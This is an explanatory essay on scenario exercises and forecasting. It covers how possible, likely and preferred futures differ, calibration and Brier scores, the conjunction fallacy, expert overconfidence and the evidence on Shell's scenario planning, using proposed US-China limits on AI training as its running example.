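# AI scenario exercises and the line between likely and preferred futures

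## What a claim about the future can be: possible, likely or wanted

Scenario exercises are organised attempts to think through the future. The people who run them write stories about how events could unfold, question panels of experts, ask officials to play out an invented crisis, or choose a goal and work back to the steps that would lead to it. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the think tank RAND developed scenarios for military use and the oil company Shell adopted them in its planning. Research groups and governments now use the same methods to plan for advanced AI, including superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at essentially every cognitive task.

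A story set in 2030 can describe a future its authors expect, one they merely consider possible, one they hope for, or one they fear and want somebody to prevent. These can look identical on the page, down to the invented summits and the confident past tense. A reader who means to act on the story needs to know which kind of future it describes, because a likely future calls for preparation, while a wanted one calls for work to bring it about and perhaps for debate about whether it is desirable.

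### From Amara's three classes to Voros's cone

The usual vocabulary starts from three classes of future (possible, probable and preferable), which futurists associate with papers by Roy Amara from 1974 and 1981. Norman Henchey added a fourth, the plausible, in 1978. The diagram that now goes with these classes is a cone on its side, with its tip at the present and its wide end towards the future. Gall and colleagues trace the first version to the US Department of Defense in late 1986. Joseph Voros, who began using the cone in 2000 as a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, later extended it and gave each class a verb.

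*The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines a possible future as one that "might" happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet (its example is warp drive). A plausible future "could" happen, given how we currently understand physics and society. A probable future is "likely to" happen, usually because present trends lead there. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Voros puts a single "projected" future, the continuation of business as usual, at the centre of the cone, and a ring of "preposterous" futures, which people dismiss as ridiculous, outside the possible ones.

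Preferable futures are those that "should" happen, and they do not fit into the nest. Voros lets them range over everything from the projected to the preposterous, since one person may want things to go on as they are and another may want something that sounds absurd. Whether a future should happen is a separate question from how likely it is. For example, a safety campaigner and a chip manufacturer could both put the chance of an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training, the computing-heavy process by which developers produce a model from data, at one in ten, even though the campaigner hopes for it and the manufacturer fears it. Two campaigners who want the agreement equally could put the chance at one in fifty and one in two. What people want therefore has no logical bearing on what they ought to expect. Gall and colleagues accordingly relabel the class on their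 own cone as preferred "by Group X due to Reasons Y+Z".

Voros treats every class as a subjective judgement, made in the present and open to revision. The Apollo 11 Moon landing, for example, passed through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. Even so, events can test a judgement about what is probable in a way that they cannot test one about what is preferable. If the two governments sign an agreement in 2029, that counts in favour of whoever called it likely, but it doesn't show that the agreement was good. Judging that would require looking at what the agreement did and arguing about what matters.

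What people want can affect what is likely, because people work for what they want and their work can make it more likely. A forecaster should therefore count a president's desire for a deal as evidence that it will happen. The forecaster's own desire for a deal is evidence only if the forecaster can influence the outcome.

### One agreement, five kinds of claim

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort studies of the future by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. They split each group in two. According to a summary by FoAM, an arts and futures laboratory, the first group contains both plain forecasts and "what if" studies. Börjeson and colleagues call all of these studies "scenarios", even the forecasts, though they concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have objected. Using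 one word so broadly is one source of the confusion. It helps to distinguish five kinds of claim, any of which the sentence "by 2030 the United States and China agree limits on AI training" can express.

A claim about the future is a **forecast** when it states how likely the outcome is, which people can later score against events. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, the chance of a formal agreement "to limit frontier AI training or deployment before 2029" stood at 7% in November 2025 and 9% in June 2026. A looser Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), stood at 19% for 2030 in July 2025. The later deadline explains some of the gap, but that question also accepts a treaty that only monitors AI development.

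Recent diplomacy shows why such wording matters. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, at Shenzhen, their leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). They also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, though neither side has explained how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these reports describes a limit on training, but a forecaster who had predicted only "an AI deal" could still claim success.

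A **conditional forecast** states how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. In one pair on Metaculus, eleven forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The first condition came true and no treaty followed, so Metaculus scored the first forecast and annulled the second. In any such pair, only the forecast whose condition is met can be tested. The difference between the two probabilities also doesn't measure how much the condition affects the outcome. Losing TikTok would hardly make a treaty five times less likely by itself, but it might be a sign of worsening relations.

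An **exploratory scenario** describes something that could happen, without implying that it is likely or good. Suppose that in 2028 a stolen American model disrupts banks in two countries, the two governments talk over their new incident channel, and the talks widen into a cap on the size of training runs. The story has no probability attached and is meant to raise questions, such as who would inspect the data centres. Authors can test such a story without predicting anything. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, for example, took its AI scenarios through feedback sessions with an independent group of experts.

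A **normative scenario** describes a future that its authors want or fear, in order to guide action. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also finds it "plausible enough to aim for", which is a judgement about the world rather than about values. Since there is little point in recommending the impossible, every serious normative scenario probably contains a similar judgement.

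A **plan** says who should do what. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. Someone can think this is the right plan and still give it a 2% chance of adoption. The plan does, however, depend on a conditional forecast that the danger will fall if states adopt these measures.

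### Accurate and useful

Weather forecasters have long had to separate a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993) distinguishes three ways for a forecast to be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how well it matches what happens, and value is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. A forecast can have quality without value. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a prediction of clear skies over the Sahara.

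For the other kinds of claim, "accurate" has to mean something else, and for some of them it means rather little.

| Claim | What makes it accurate | What makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Stated probabilities fit what happens, over many cases | Somebody decides better for knowing it |
| Conditional forecast | The same, among cases where the condition came true | It helps people to choose between actions, or to react to early signs |
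| Exploratory scenario | No step conflicts with what is known | Readers prepare for something they would have missed |
| Normative scenario | The route it describes could work | Readers see more clearly what to aim for or avoid |
| Plan | Carrying it out would have the promised effect | Somebody is able to carry it out, and it beats the alternatives |

Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, defend the looser standard. They argue that a scientist sets out to test a model of the world, while a futures researcher tries to suggest one that is good enough to permit choices. That is fair, but the claim that a scenario helped people choose well is also a factual one, and somebody has to check it.

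### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be checked with arithmetic. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about three quarters of the events given a 75% chance should happen. Kolassa illustrates this with an invented record of 64 forecasts. Of the 12 events given a 75% chance, 9 happened, which is perfect calibration. Of the 8 events given a 0% chance, 2 happened, so this forecaster rules events out too readily.

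The standard score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, takes each possible outcome, squares the difference between its forecast probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), adds these up, and averages over all the forecasts. For a yes-or-no question with forecast probability $f$ and result $x$, this comes to $2(f-x)^2$. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Many later writers drop the factor of 2, so that their scale ends at 1.) With a 9% forecast of a US–China agreement:

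No agreement: $2(0.09-0)^2 = 0.016$  
Agreement: $2(0.09-1)^2 = 1.656$

One result proves very little, since events with a 9% chance do happen, but the score becomes informative over a series of forecasts. Brier's example has ten rain forecasts with a score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That forecaster would also have been perfectly calibrated, so a good forecaster must not only be calibrated but also tell the wet days from the dry ones.

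Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and this one has that property. Suppose you believe the probability is 9%. If you say 9%, your expected score is $2(0.09 \times 0.91^2 + 0.91 \times 0.09^2)$, or 0.164. If you say 30% to encourage the negotiators, it rises to 0.252. Rounding down to zero also gives a worse score, 0.18.

This formula cannot score a scenario without a probability, because events supply $x$ but there is no $f$. An author who privately gave the story of the stolen model a 2% chance could have written the same text as one who gave it 80%. Even if the story comes true in every detail, we cannot tell from the outcome which of them understood the world better. If only half of it comes true, the scenario is even harder to judge, because nobody has said which half was supposed to count. People have long disagreed about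 whether scenario writers should therefore attach probabilities.

### Three ways to blur the line

A document can reasonably mix different kinds of claim. Börjeson and colleagues note that a single study can contain several types of scenario. Problems arise when a judgement of one kind is mistaken for another, which can happen in three ways that call for different remedies.

*The author's hope or fear shifts their probability estimate.* For example, a campaigner sincerely comes to believe that the outcome they want has a 30% chance, when their evidence supports 9%. Psychologists call this desirability bias, the tendency to rate an outcome as more likely because one wants it. Fear can also distort the estimate, as when someone terrified of an arms race concludes that no agreement is possible.

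*The author selects a story for its effect but presents it as a forecast.* This campaigner still puts the chance of the agreement at 9%, but writes as if it is coming because momentum attracts support. In Murphy's terms, the forecast lacks consistency because it doesn't match what the campaigner believes, whereas the sincere campaigner's forecast is consistent but loses quality. Outsiders will struggle to tell the two campaigners apart, because a forecast alone does not reveal what the forecaster thought. Brooks and Doswell (1996) could not assess the consistency of a set of weather forecasts for the same reason.

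A dreaded future serves this purpose as well as a preferred one. Voros pairs the preferable with a "shadow" class of futures that people think should never be allowed to happen, and Gall and colleagues list creating fear or urgency, alongside hope, among the purposes of scenarios. A grim story is therefore not proof that its author has resisted wishful thinking, or that the author is manipulating readers. The AI Futures Project published the alarming *AI 2027*, which it offered as a forecast, before *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) introduces as a "prescription" from the group behind the earlier prediction. People who sincerely expected disaster would publish in that order, but so would people who had chosen the disaster to promote the prescription.

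*The reader takes an exploration for a forecast.* This can happen even when the author has done nothing wrong. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo dated June 2028, in which AI has displaced masses of office workers, unemployment stands at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) nevertheless said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. The Dow Jones index lost over 800 points on the Monday after publication, and DePorre (2026) named the memo as the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that a work of fiction may have caused part of the dip, and Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*,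 warned that it is hard to know why markets move on a given day.

The headline is better evidence of misreading than the sell-off is, because an investor who had never considered the risk could read the memo correctly, as an exploration, and still have good reason to sell. But detail makes the mistake easy, because people tend to judge a specific story more likely than the bare event it contains, which is known as the conjunction error. The mistake can also persist long after the news coverage ends. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, attribute much of the distrust of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources, to a similar misreading. Its computer model showed where the world was heading if nothing profound changed, but readers took this as an unconditional prediction.

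## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Citrini Research's memo added a date, an unemployment rate and a fall in share prices to the vague worry that AI will displace office workers. Details like these make a story easier to believe, but each is another thing that has to happen, which makes the whole story less likely to come true.

### Eight likely steps

According to the conjunction rule, two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone:

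$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

In one story, a stolen AI model disrupts banks, and the United States and China then agree to cap training runs. An agreement is at least as likely as this story, because it happens whenever the story comes true and could also happen without a bank crisis. Anyone who accepts the 9% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave an agreement before 2029 must therefore give 9% or less to any story that ends in one by then.

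This is hard to remember while reading. Split the story into eight steps: a developer trains a model that can break into banks, thieves copy it, they attack banks in two countries, both governments trace the attack to the model, they talk over their incident channel, the talks widen to training runs, negotiators settle on a cap, and both leaders sign. Suppose a reader finds each step 80% likely. If the steps are independent, meaning that one step's happening doesn't change the chance of any other, the probability of the whole story is

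$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

So a story made of eight likely steps is itself unlikely, at 17%. Even that is nearly twice the 9% that the same reader may have accepted a minute earlier. For the whole story to be 9% likely, the average step would have to be 74% likely, and few people could tell whether a given step is 80% or 74% likely.

Steps in a story usually do depend on each other, though. Two governments that have traced an attack to the same model have more reason to talk. The general formula multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step given everything before it:

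$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_8 \mid A_1,\dots,A_7)$$

Suppose that each step still has an 80% chance overall, but that this rises to 95% if the previous step has happened and drops to 20% if it hasn't. The story's probability is then $0.8 \times 0.95^7$, or 56%. If either all the steps happen or none do, it reaches 80%, the maximum, because the whole story can't be more likely than any one of its steps. Steps that make each other less likely can lower the story's probability, even to zero.

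The probability of the whole story therefore depends on what the reader meant by 80%. If they meant "80% likely, given the story so far", they have already allowed for dependence, and the probability is 17%.

Multiplying the odds of many steps can also make an outcome seem too unlikely if the odds for later steps don't reflect success at earlier ones. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who gets through the first three stages has shown unusual strength and probably deserves better than even odds at the rest. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2% was wrong.

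### Floods, Poland and professional forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, that two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, which breaks the rule.

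Linda is a long way from scenario planning, but two of their other experiments are close to it. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983. Half of the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. (These are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating.)

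Three months later they tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The effect was weaker for a 30% drop in American oil consumption, which participants put at 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

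Some psychologists have argued that people who get Linda wrong take "probable" in an everyday sense, closer to "fitting", and so aren't making a mistake about probability. That may be true of some of the students, but it doesn't explain why 56% of another group preferred the feminist bank teller when asked which statement to bet on for $10. It also doesn't explain the Istanbul result, where the forecasters gave numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the suspension alone to mean a suspension without an invasion.

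Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by how people think about causes. Given an invasion and a diplomatic break, people tend to ask how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for both events together, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. Adding a motive has the same effect. Students found it more likely that a smuggler under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that the smuggler had killed an employee.

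A scenario writer's work is mostly supplying causes and motives. A good writer makes each step follow from the one before, so readers who check the links one at a time will find little to object to. They can easily forget to ask how likely the starting point was, or how the small doubts add up.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that relying on scenarios leads people to favour outcomes with a single clear route over outcomes with many obscure ones. Their example is a careful plan, which succeeds through a chain of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways. The success of an AI treaty, for instance, makes a better story than its failure. A senator's illness, a leaked memo or a dispute over inspectors could each stop the treaty, but any of them would look contrived in a story. The chance that at least one such event stops the treaty might still be higher than the chance that it succeeds.

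It is less clear how well these results apply to ordinary readers. The researchers designed their problems to produce the error, and they concede that the results don't measure how common it is. Training helps in some settings. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements about Linda side by side, only 36% broke the rule. But when participants couldn't compare the two statements, those with statistical training did about as badly as everyone else, and people who read a scenario don't usually see the bare outcome next to the story.

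### Imagining and explaining

The Istanbul forecasters read a detail that somebody else had supplied, but in other experiments people did the imagining themselves. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In a paper published in 1978, he reported that students tended to give better odds to the candidate whose victory they had imagined. Imagining a victory gave them no new evidence, so they had no good reason to change their estimates.

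Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found similar effects for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested or winning a prize. They also went door to door in Tempe, Arizona, where they told some residents about the benefits of cable television and invited others to picture themselves enjoying the same benefits. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of those asked to picture it subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The difference is large, but subscribing is a choice, and imagining cable television may have made people want it more rather than expect it more. That distinction is important for scenarios meant to prompt action.

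In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler argued that people have to treat an outcome as true for a while to explain or imagine it, and that they don't fully drop that assumption afterwards. They view the problem in terms of that outcome, interpret the evidence to fit it, and look less hard for alternatives.

A study by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman suggests that considering a second outcome can reduce overconfidence in the first, within limits. As Global Cognition summarises it, students who explained only one result of a sports match became too confident in that result. Those who also explained another result were less biased, even when the alternative was only a closer win for the same team. But students who had to explain an alternative they found implausible became more confident in the first result. A scenario author who sets a carefully argued disaster beside an unconvincing happy ending may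 therefore make the disaster seem more likely than if the happy ending were left out.

Most of these participants were students who answered straight after the exercise, so we can't tell from these studies how long the effect lasts. There is also little direct evidence about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Those headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about AI's immediate harms. But these results are about concern and headlines, so they don't show whether a detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely. A closer test, which nobody seems to have published, would give some readers *AI 2027* and others a plain list of its main claims, then ask everyone to estimate the chances of several rival outcomes.

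### Tetlock's experts

Experts might resist a good story about their subject, since they know what usually happens. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political predictions, tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants were selling scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine more futures will be less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock compared the probabilities experts gave before and after working through scenarios about Japan's economy and the break-up of Canada.

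The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results on Econlib (2006). Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities for the rival outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will occur. Afterwards the experts thought every outcome more likely, and in the Canadian exercise the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that then didn't happen.

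A sum of 158% sounds like an absurd blunder, but it is easy to see how a sensible person could get there. Imagine an expert who starts with a 70% chance that Canada holds together and 30% that it breaks up. The expert then thinks through Quebec leaving alone (35%), Quebec leaving and the eastern provinces clinging to Ontario (28%), and Alberta drifting towards the United States (25%). Each figure looks defensible while the expert is thinking about that future. But the break-up now has 88% in all, and the expert never went back to cut the original 70%. (These figures are invented.)

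Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better in most of the book, but the scenario exercises misled foxes who specialised in the topic more than anyone else. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories and did better. Presumably the specialist foxes had both the knowledge to fill in a story and the willingness to take it seriously.

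The impossible sum would be a mistake whatever had happened in Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because Canada stayed together and any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously was going to look bad. Yet Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by little more than one percentage point. The same exercise about Yugoslavia in 1989, before the country broke up, might have made the foxes' forecasts more accurate.

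Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, report a similar pattern in how experts think about the past. Experts with strong theories tended to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way. Imagining specific alternatives in detail could surprise many of them, but the more effort they put into this, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many alternatives.

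### How much does wanting matter?

The effects described so far could influence a reader who has no stake in the outcome. Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, would add to them. The evidence that it is common is patchier than most people assume.

The clearest evidence that wanting an outcome makes people expect it comes from a card game that psychologists have used since the early 1950s. Participants learn how many cards in a deck are marked, then predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. Outside this game the effect is much harder to find. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the evidence for the bias is limited, despite the popularity of the idea. They also discuss how desire could make people less optimistic. Someone waiting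 for exam results may expect the worst because they care so much.

The review distinguishes desirability bias from optimism in general. A start-up founder may overrate the company's chances because they want to be rich, or because they know their own plan well but know little about their competitors' plans. Only the first is desirability bias. Researchers can't separate the two causes with surveys that only show people are too hopeful, so they prefer experiments that vary what people want and hold everything else fixed.

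Krizan and Windschitl report in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that desire affects people's predictions of whether something will happen more reliably than it affects the probabilities they state. One reason may be that someone who has to choose between two outcomes that look equally likely may as well name the one they would enjoy. A scenario writer has to make such choices repeatedly. For example, the president in the story must either sign or refuse, even if the writer puts the chance of signing at 55%. An author with unbiased probabilities can therefore write a story that leans towards their hopes (or fears) at every close call.

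Football fans provide the strongest evidence that wanting an outcome can distort real forecasts. For *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor collected predictions from American football fans in every week of the 2008 season. The fans had a financial reason to be accurate and saw the results each week. They were still too optimistic about their favourite teams, and their bias was as large after four months as after four weeks. The researchers could attribute this bias to desire because they compared fans with different favourites across different match-ups. They suggest that experience may help people tell strong teams from weak ones but also give them better excuses for biased predictions.

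Fans are partisan by definition, so AI forecasters may not resemble them. But fans soon learn who won, whereas people who forecast superintelligence may wait years for a result. Many of these forecasters also work on AI and can influence what happens, while most of this research concerns outcomes that people don't expect to influence.

### Two defences of detail

Scenario writers can reply, with some justification, that nobody expects every detail to come true because a story stands for a whole class of similar futures. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran Event 201, an exercise about a new coronavirus that spreads from pigs to people in Brazil. Within months, a new coronavirus was spreading from China. It would be unreasonable to fault the exercise for the detail about pigs. Tversky and Kahneman also note that a more specific forecast can be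 more useful even when it is less likely to be right, as with a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation rather than 3% to 12%.

The reply works only if someone defines the class. If the story about the banks stands for any agreement that follows an AI accident, the class could be several times as likely as the story itself. If it stands for any improvement in relations between the two countries, the class could be more likely still, and the author can claim success after almost any summit. Successes are also easy to pick out afterwards. A fair count of pandemic exercises would include Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States that has never happened.

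The reply can't justify the Istanbul forecasters' estimates of 0.47% for an invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations and 0.14% for a suspension of any kind. Even if they took the invasion to stand for any act of Soviet aggression, aggression followed by a suspension is only one way a suspension could happen, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The same holds for any broader class of events they might have had in mind.

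The better defence of detailed stories is that people neglect outcomes they have never pictured, and stories can correct this. When one group gives 2.2% to a flood and another gives 3.1% to an earthquake and a flood, at least one estimate is wrong, but the conjunction rule doesn't show which. The students asked only about a flood may have forgotten about earthquakes and guessed too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

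Tetlock's experiments offer a way to test this defence. If a story corrects for a neglected possibility, readers should lower the probability of rival outcomes by as much as they raise that one. Tetlock's experts raised the probability of one outcome after another without lowering the rest enough, so at least part of the increase wasn't a correction. A reader who raises the probability of an AI agreement from 9% to 15% after reading a story about one may be right, but those six points have to come from the futures without an agreement, including those nobody has written a story about.

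## Scenario planning and the evidence for it

A vivid story about one future can make readers forget the others. Scenario planners try to prevent this by writing several contrasting stories and asking how a plan would fare in each. They mostly don't claim to know which story will come true. Tetlock found that scenarios distorted experts' probabilities, but this doesn't settle whether the method is useful, because people could make better decisions even if their probabilities got worse.

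### From nuclear war to the oil business

In the late 1950s, researchers at RAND began describing possible states of the world in which a weapon or a military strategy would have to work. Herman Kahn, the best known of them, became notorious for arguing that people could survive a thermonuclear war. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold similar methods to companies. According to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), companies were receptive because their forecasts mostly extended recent economic figures, and by the end of the 1960s many planners thought they had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come.

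Shell was an early client. At its French subsidiary, the economist Pierre Wack tried Kahn's approach on two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Each could go either way, which made four scenarios. This two-by-two grid later became the standard format, but Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls being disappointed with it because it only combined uncertainties everybody already knew about and led to strategies that were simplistic and contradicted each other. Wack joined Shell's planning department in London in 1971 and worked with Ted Newland, who had already brought Kahn's ideas into the company.

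### The usual procedure

Most practitioners now use some version of the grid, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). Wack's disciple Peter Schwartz, who spread the method through the consultancy Global Business Network, divided the work into eight steps. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) lists them alongside other writers' steps. Suppose a European government uses Schwartz's steps to plan for an international agreement on AI.

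1. Choose a focal question. Should the government set up an agency now that could inspect data centres under such an agreement?
2. List the local factors that would decide whether the agency succeeds, such as the supply of inspectors and their legal right to enter private buildings.
3. List the driving forces in the wider world that lie behind these factors, such as relations between the United States and China, the price of chips and public opinion.
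4. Rank the forces by importance and uncertainty. Anything important but nearly certain belongs in every story. Wack calls these "predetermined elements" and compares them to monsoon rain that has already fallen on the upper Ganges and will reach the cities downstream within days.
5. Use the two most important and uncertain forces as the axes of a grid. Here they might be whether the two powers agree to limit AI training and whether training still requires huge data centres.
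6. Write a story for each of the four combinations.
7. Work out the implications by testing each option in each story.
8. Choose signposts, meaning early events that would suggest which story is unfolding. A highly capable model trained on a few scattered computers would be one.

For the full agency, step 7 might look like this:

| | Training needs huge data centres | Training works on scattered computers |
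|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | The agency has work from the first day | Inspectors can't find what they are meant to inspect |
| **No agreement** | The agency is idle, but ready if talks resume | The government has wasted its money |

A cheaper option, such as training twenty inspectors and postponing the rest, might be what planners call robust, meaning acceptable in all four stories.

An agreement occurs in half of the grid, although Metaculus forecasters gave one only a 9% chance before 2029. People have long disagreed about whether scenarios should include probabilities. But without them, a government could easily prepare for an agreement as if it had a 50% chance.

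### Did Shell foresee the oil shock?

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Shell's reputation for scenario planning rests largely on this event. According to the business magazine strategy+business, scenario planning alerted Shell's directors to this and other crises in advance. Shell (2024) makes the softer claim that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

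Wack's account is more modest than the legend. In 1971 the team presented four scenarios, and Shell's top managers couldn't see how to use them. The planners then studied each oil-producing country. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but couldn't usefully spend much more money, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but had limited reserves. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so the team concluded that producers would hold back supply while demand kept growing.

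In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios, three of which included a supply disruption in 1975, when oil companies expected to renegotiate a price agreement with the producers. Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. By his account, the team treated a disruption as certain in 1973, although they didn't know when it would come or how far prices would rise. The embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts.

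Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) that a Shell study from January 1971 didn't consider any oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In the scenario book of January 1973, the highest price was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, which was about right. The scenarios had moved Shell's thinking a long way in the right direction, but even their highest price was little more than half the real one. A planning paper of May 1973 did warn governments of a threat to the industrialised world, but it described the scenario behind the warning as "an extreme assumption", which doesn't fit well with Wack's memory of having been certain.

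Both men have reputations at stake, since Wack was describing the method that had made him famous and Jefferson is recalling, half a century later, how often he was right when Wack and Newland were wrong. The printed price of $6.15 is harder to dispute than either man's memory of what people believed.

Historians also disagree about how much the scenarios affected Shell. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021), who worked in the scenario archives at Oxford, traces much of the exaggeration to Wack's own articles and thinks Schwartz added to the myth. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Turnbull (2022) reports Fosbrook's doubt that the scenarios changed Shell's operations at all, but finds evidence in Wack's papers that they influenced the company.

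But scenarios can influence a company without benefiting it. A former head of planning at Shell told Jefferson that the early scenario work led directly to investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of a reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built at a profit, and it sold its share back. If the scenarios did lead to that purchase, any assessment of them should count it alongside the oil shock.

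The case shows that Shell's planners understood the producers' interests unusually well. The historian Madureira credits Wack, Newland and James Akins, an American official, with guessing what was coming. But Akins did so without Shell's scenario team, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages. Nobody can say how much the scenarios helped, because we don't know how Shell would have done without them.

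The part of Shell's work that succeeded also looks more like forecasting than scenario planning. Wack's team ruled out the futures they found implausible and pressed their managers to accept that a disruption was coming. They were right, but the same persuasion would have worked just as well if they had been wrong. Jefferson reports that Wack and Newland later paid too little attention to the risks in the Middle East, and that in 1976 he convinced only one colleague on the team of his hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall. Shell's scenario book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup "in Saudi Arabia or Iran". The Shah fell the next year and oil prices jumped. strategy+business counts that shock as another success for the method.

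### Satisfaction, changed thinking and better results

Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) think scenario analysis is valuable, but they accept in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that anecdotes of success can't show that it works in general. For the European Environment Agency, researchers at RAND reviewed 52 works that tried to evaluate scenarios. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make, and no study that had gone back to check whether organisations that used scenarios had chosen more robust strategies.

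Much of the confusion about whether scenario exercises work comes from failing to separate whether participants liked the exercise, whether it changed their minds and whether it led to better results. The first is the easiest to show. At a Californian water agency, researchers presented the uncertainties of climate change to managers and officials in three forms: traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and scenarios selected by computer analysis because the agency's plans were vulnerable in them. According to the European Environment Agency, participants found the traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and the most objective, but also said these gave them less of the information they needed for planning. Participants' opinions of a workshop's clarity or objectivity are therefore weak evidence of whether it helped them plan.

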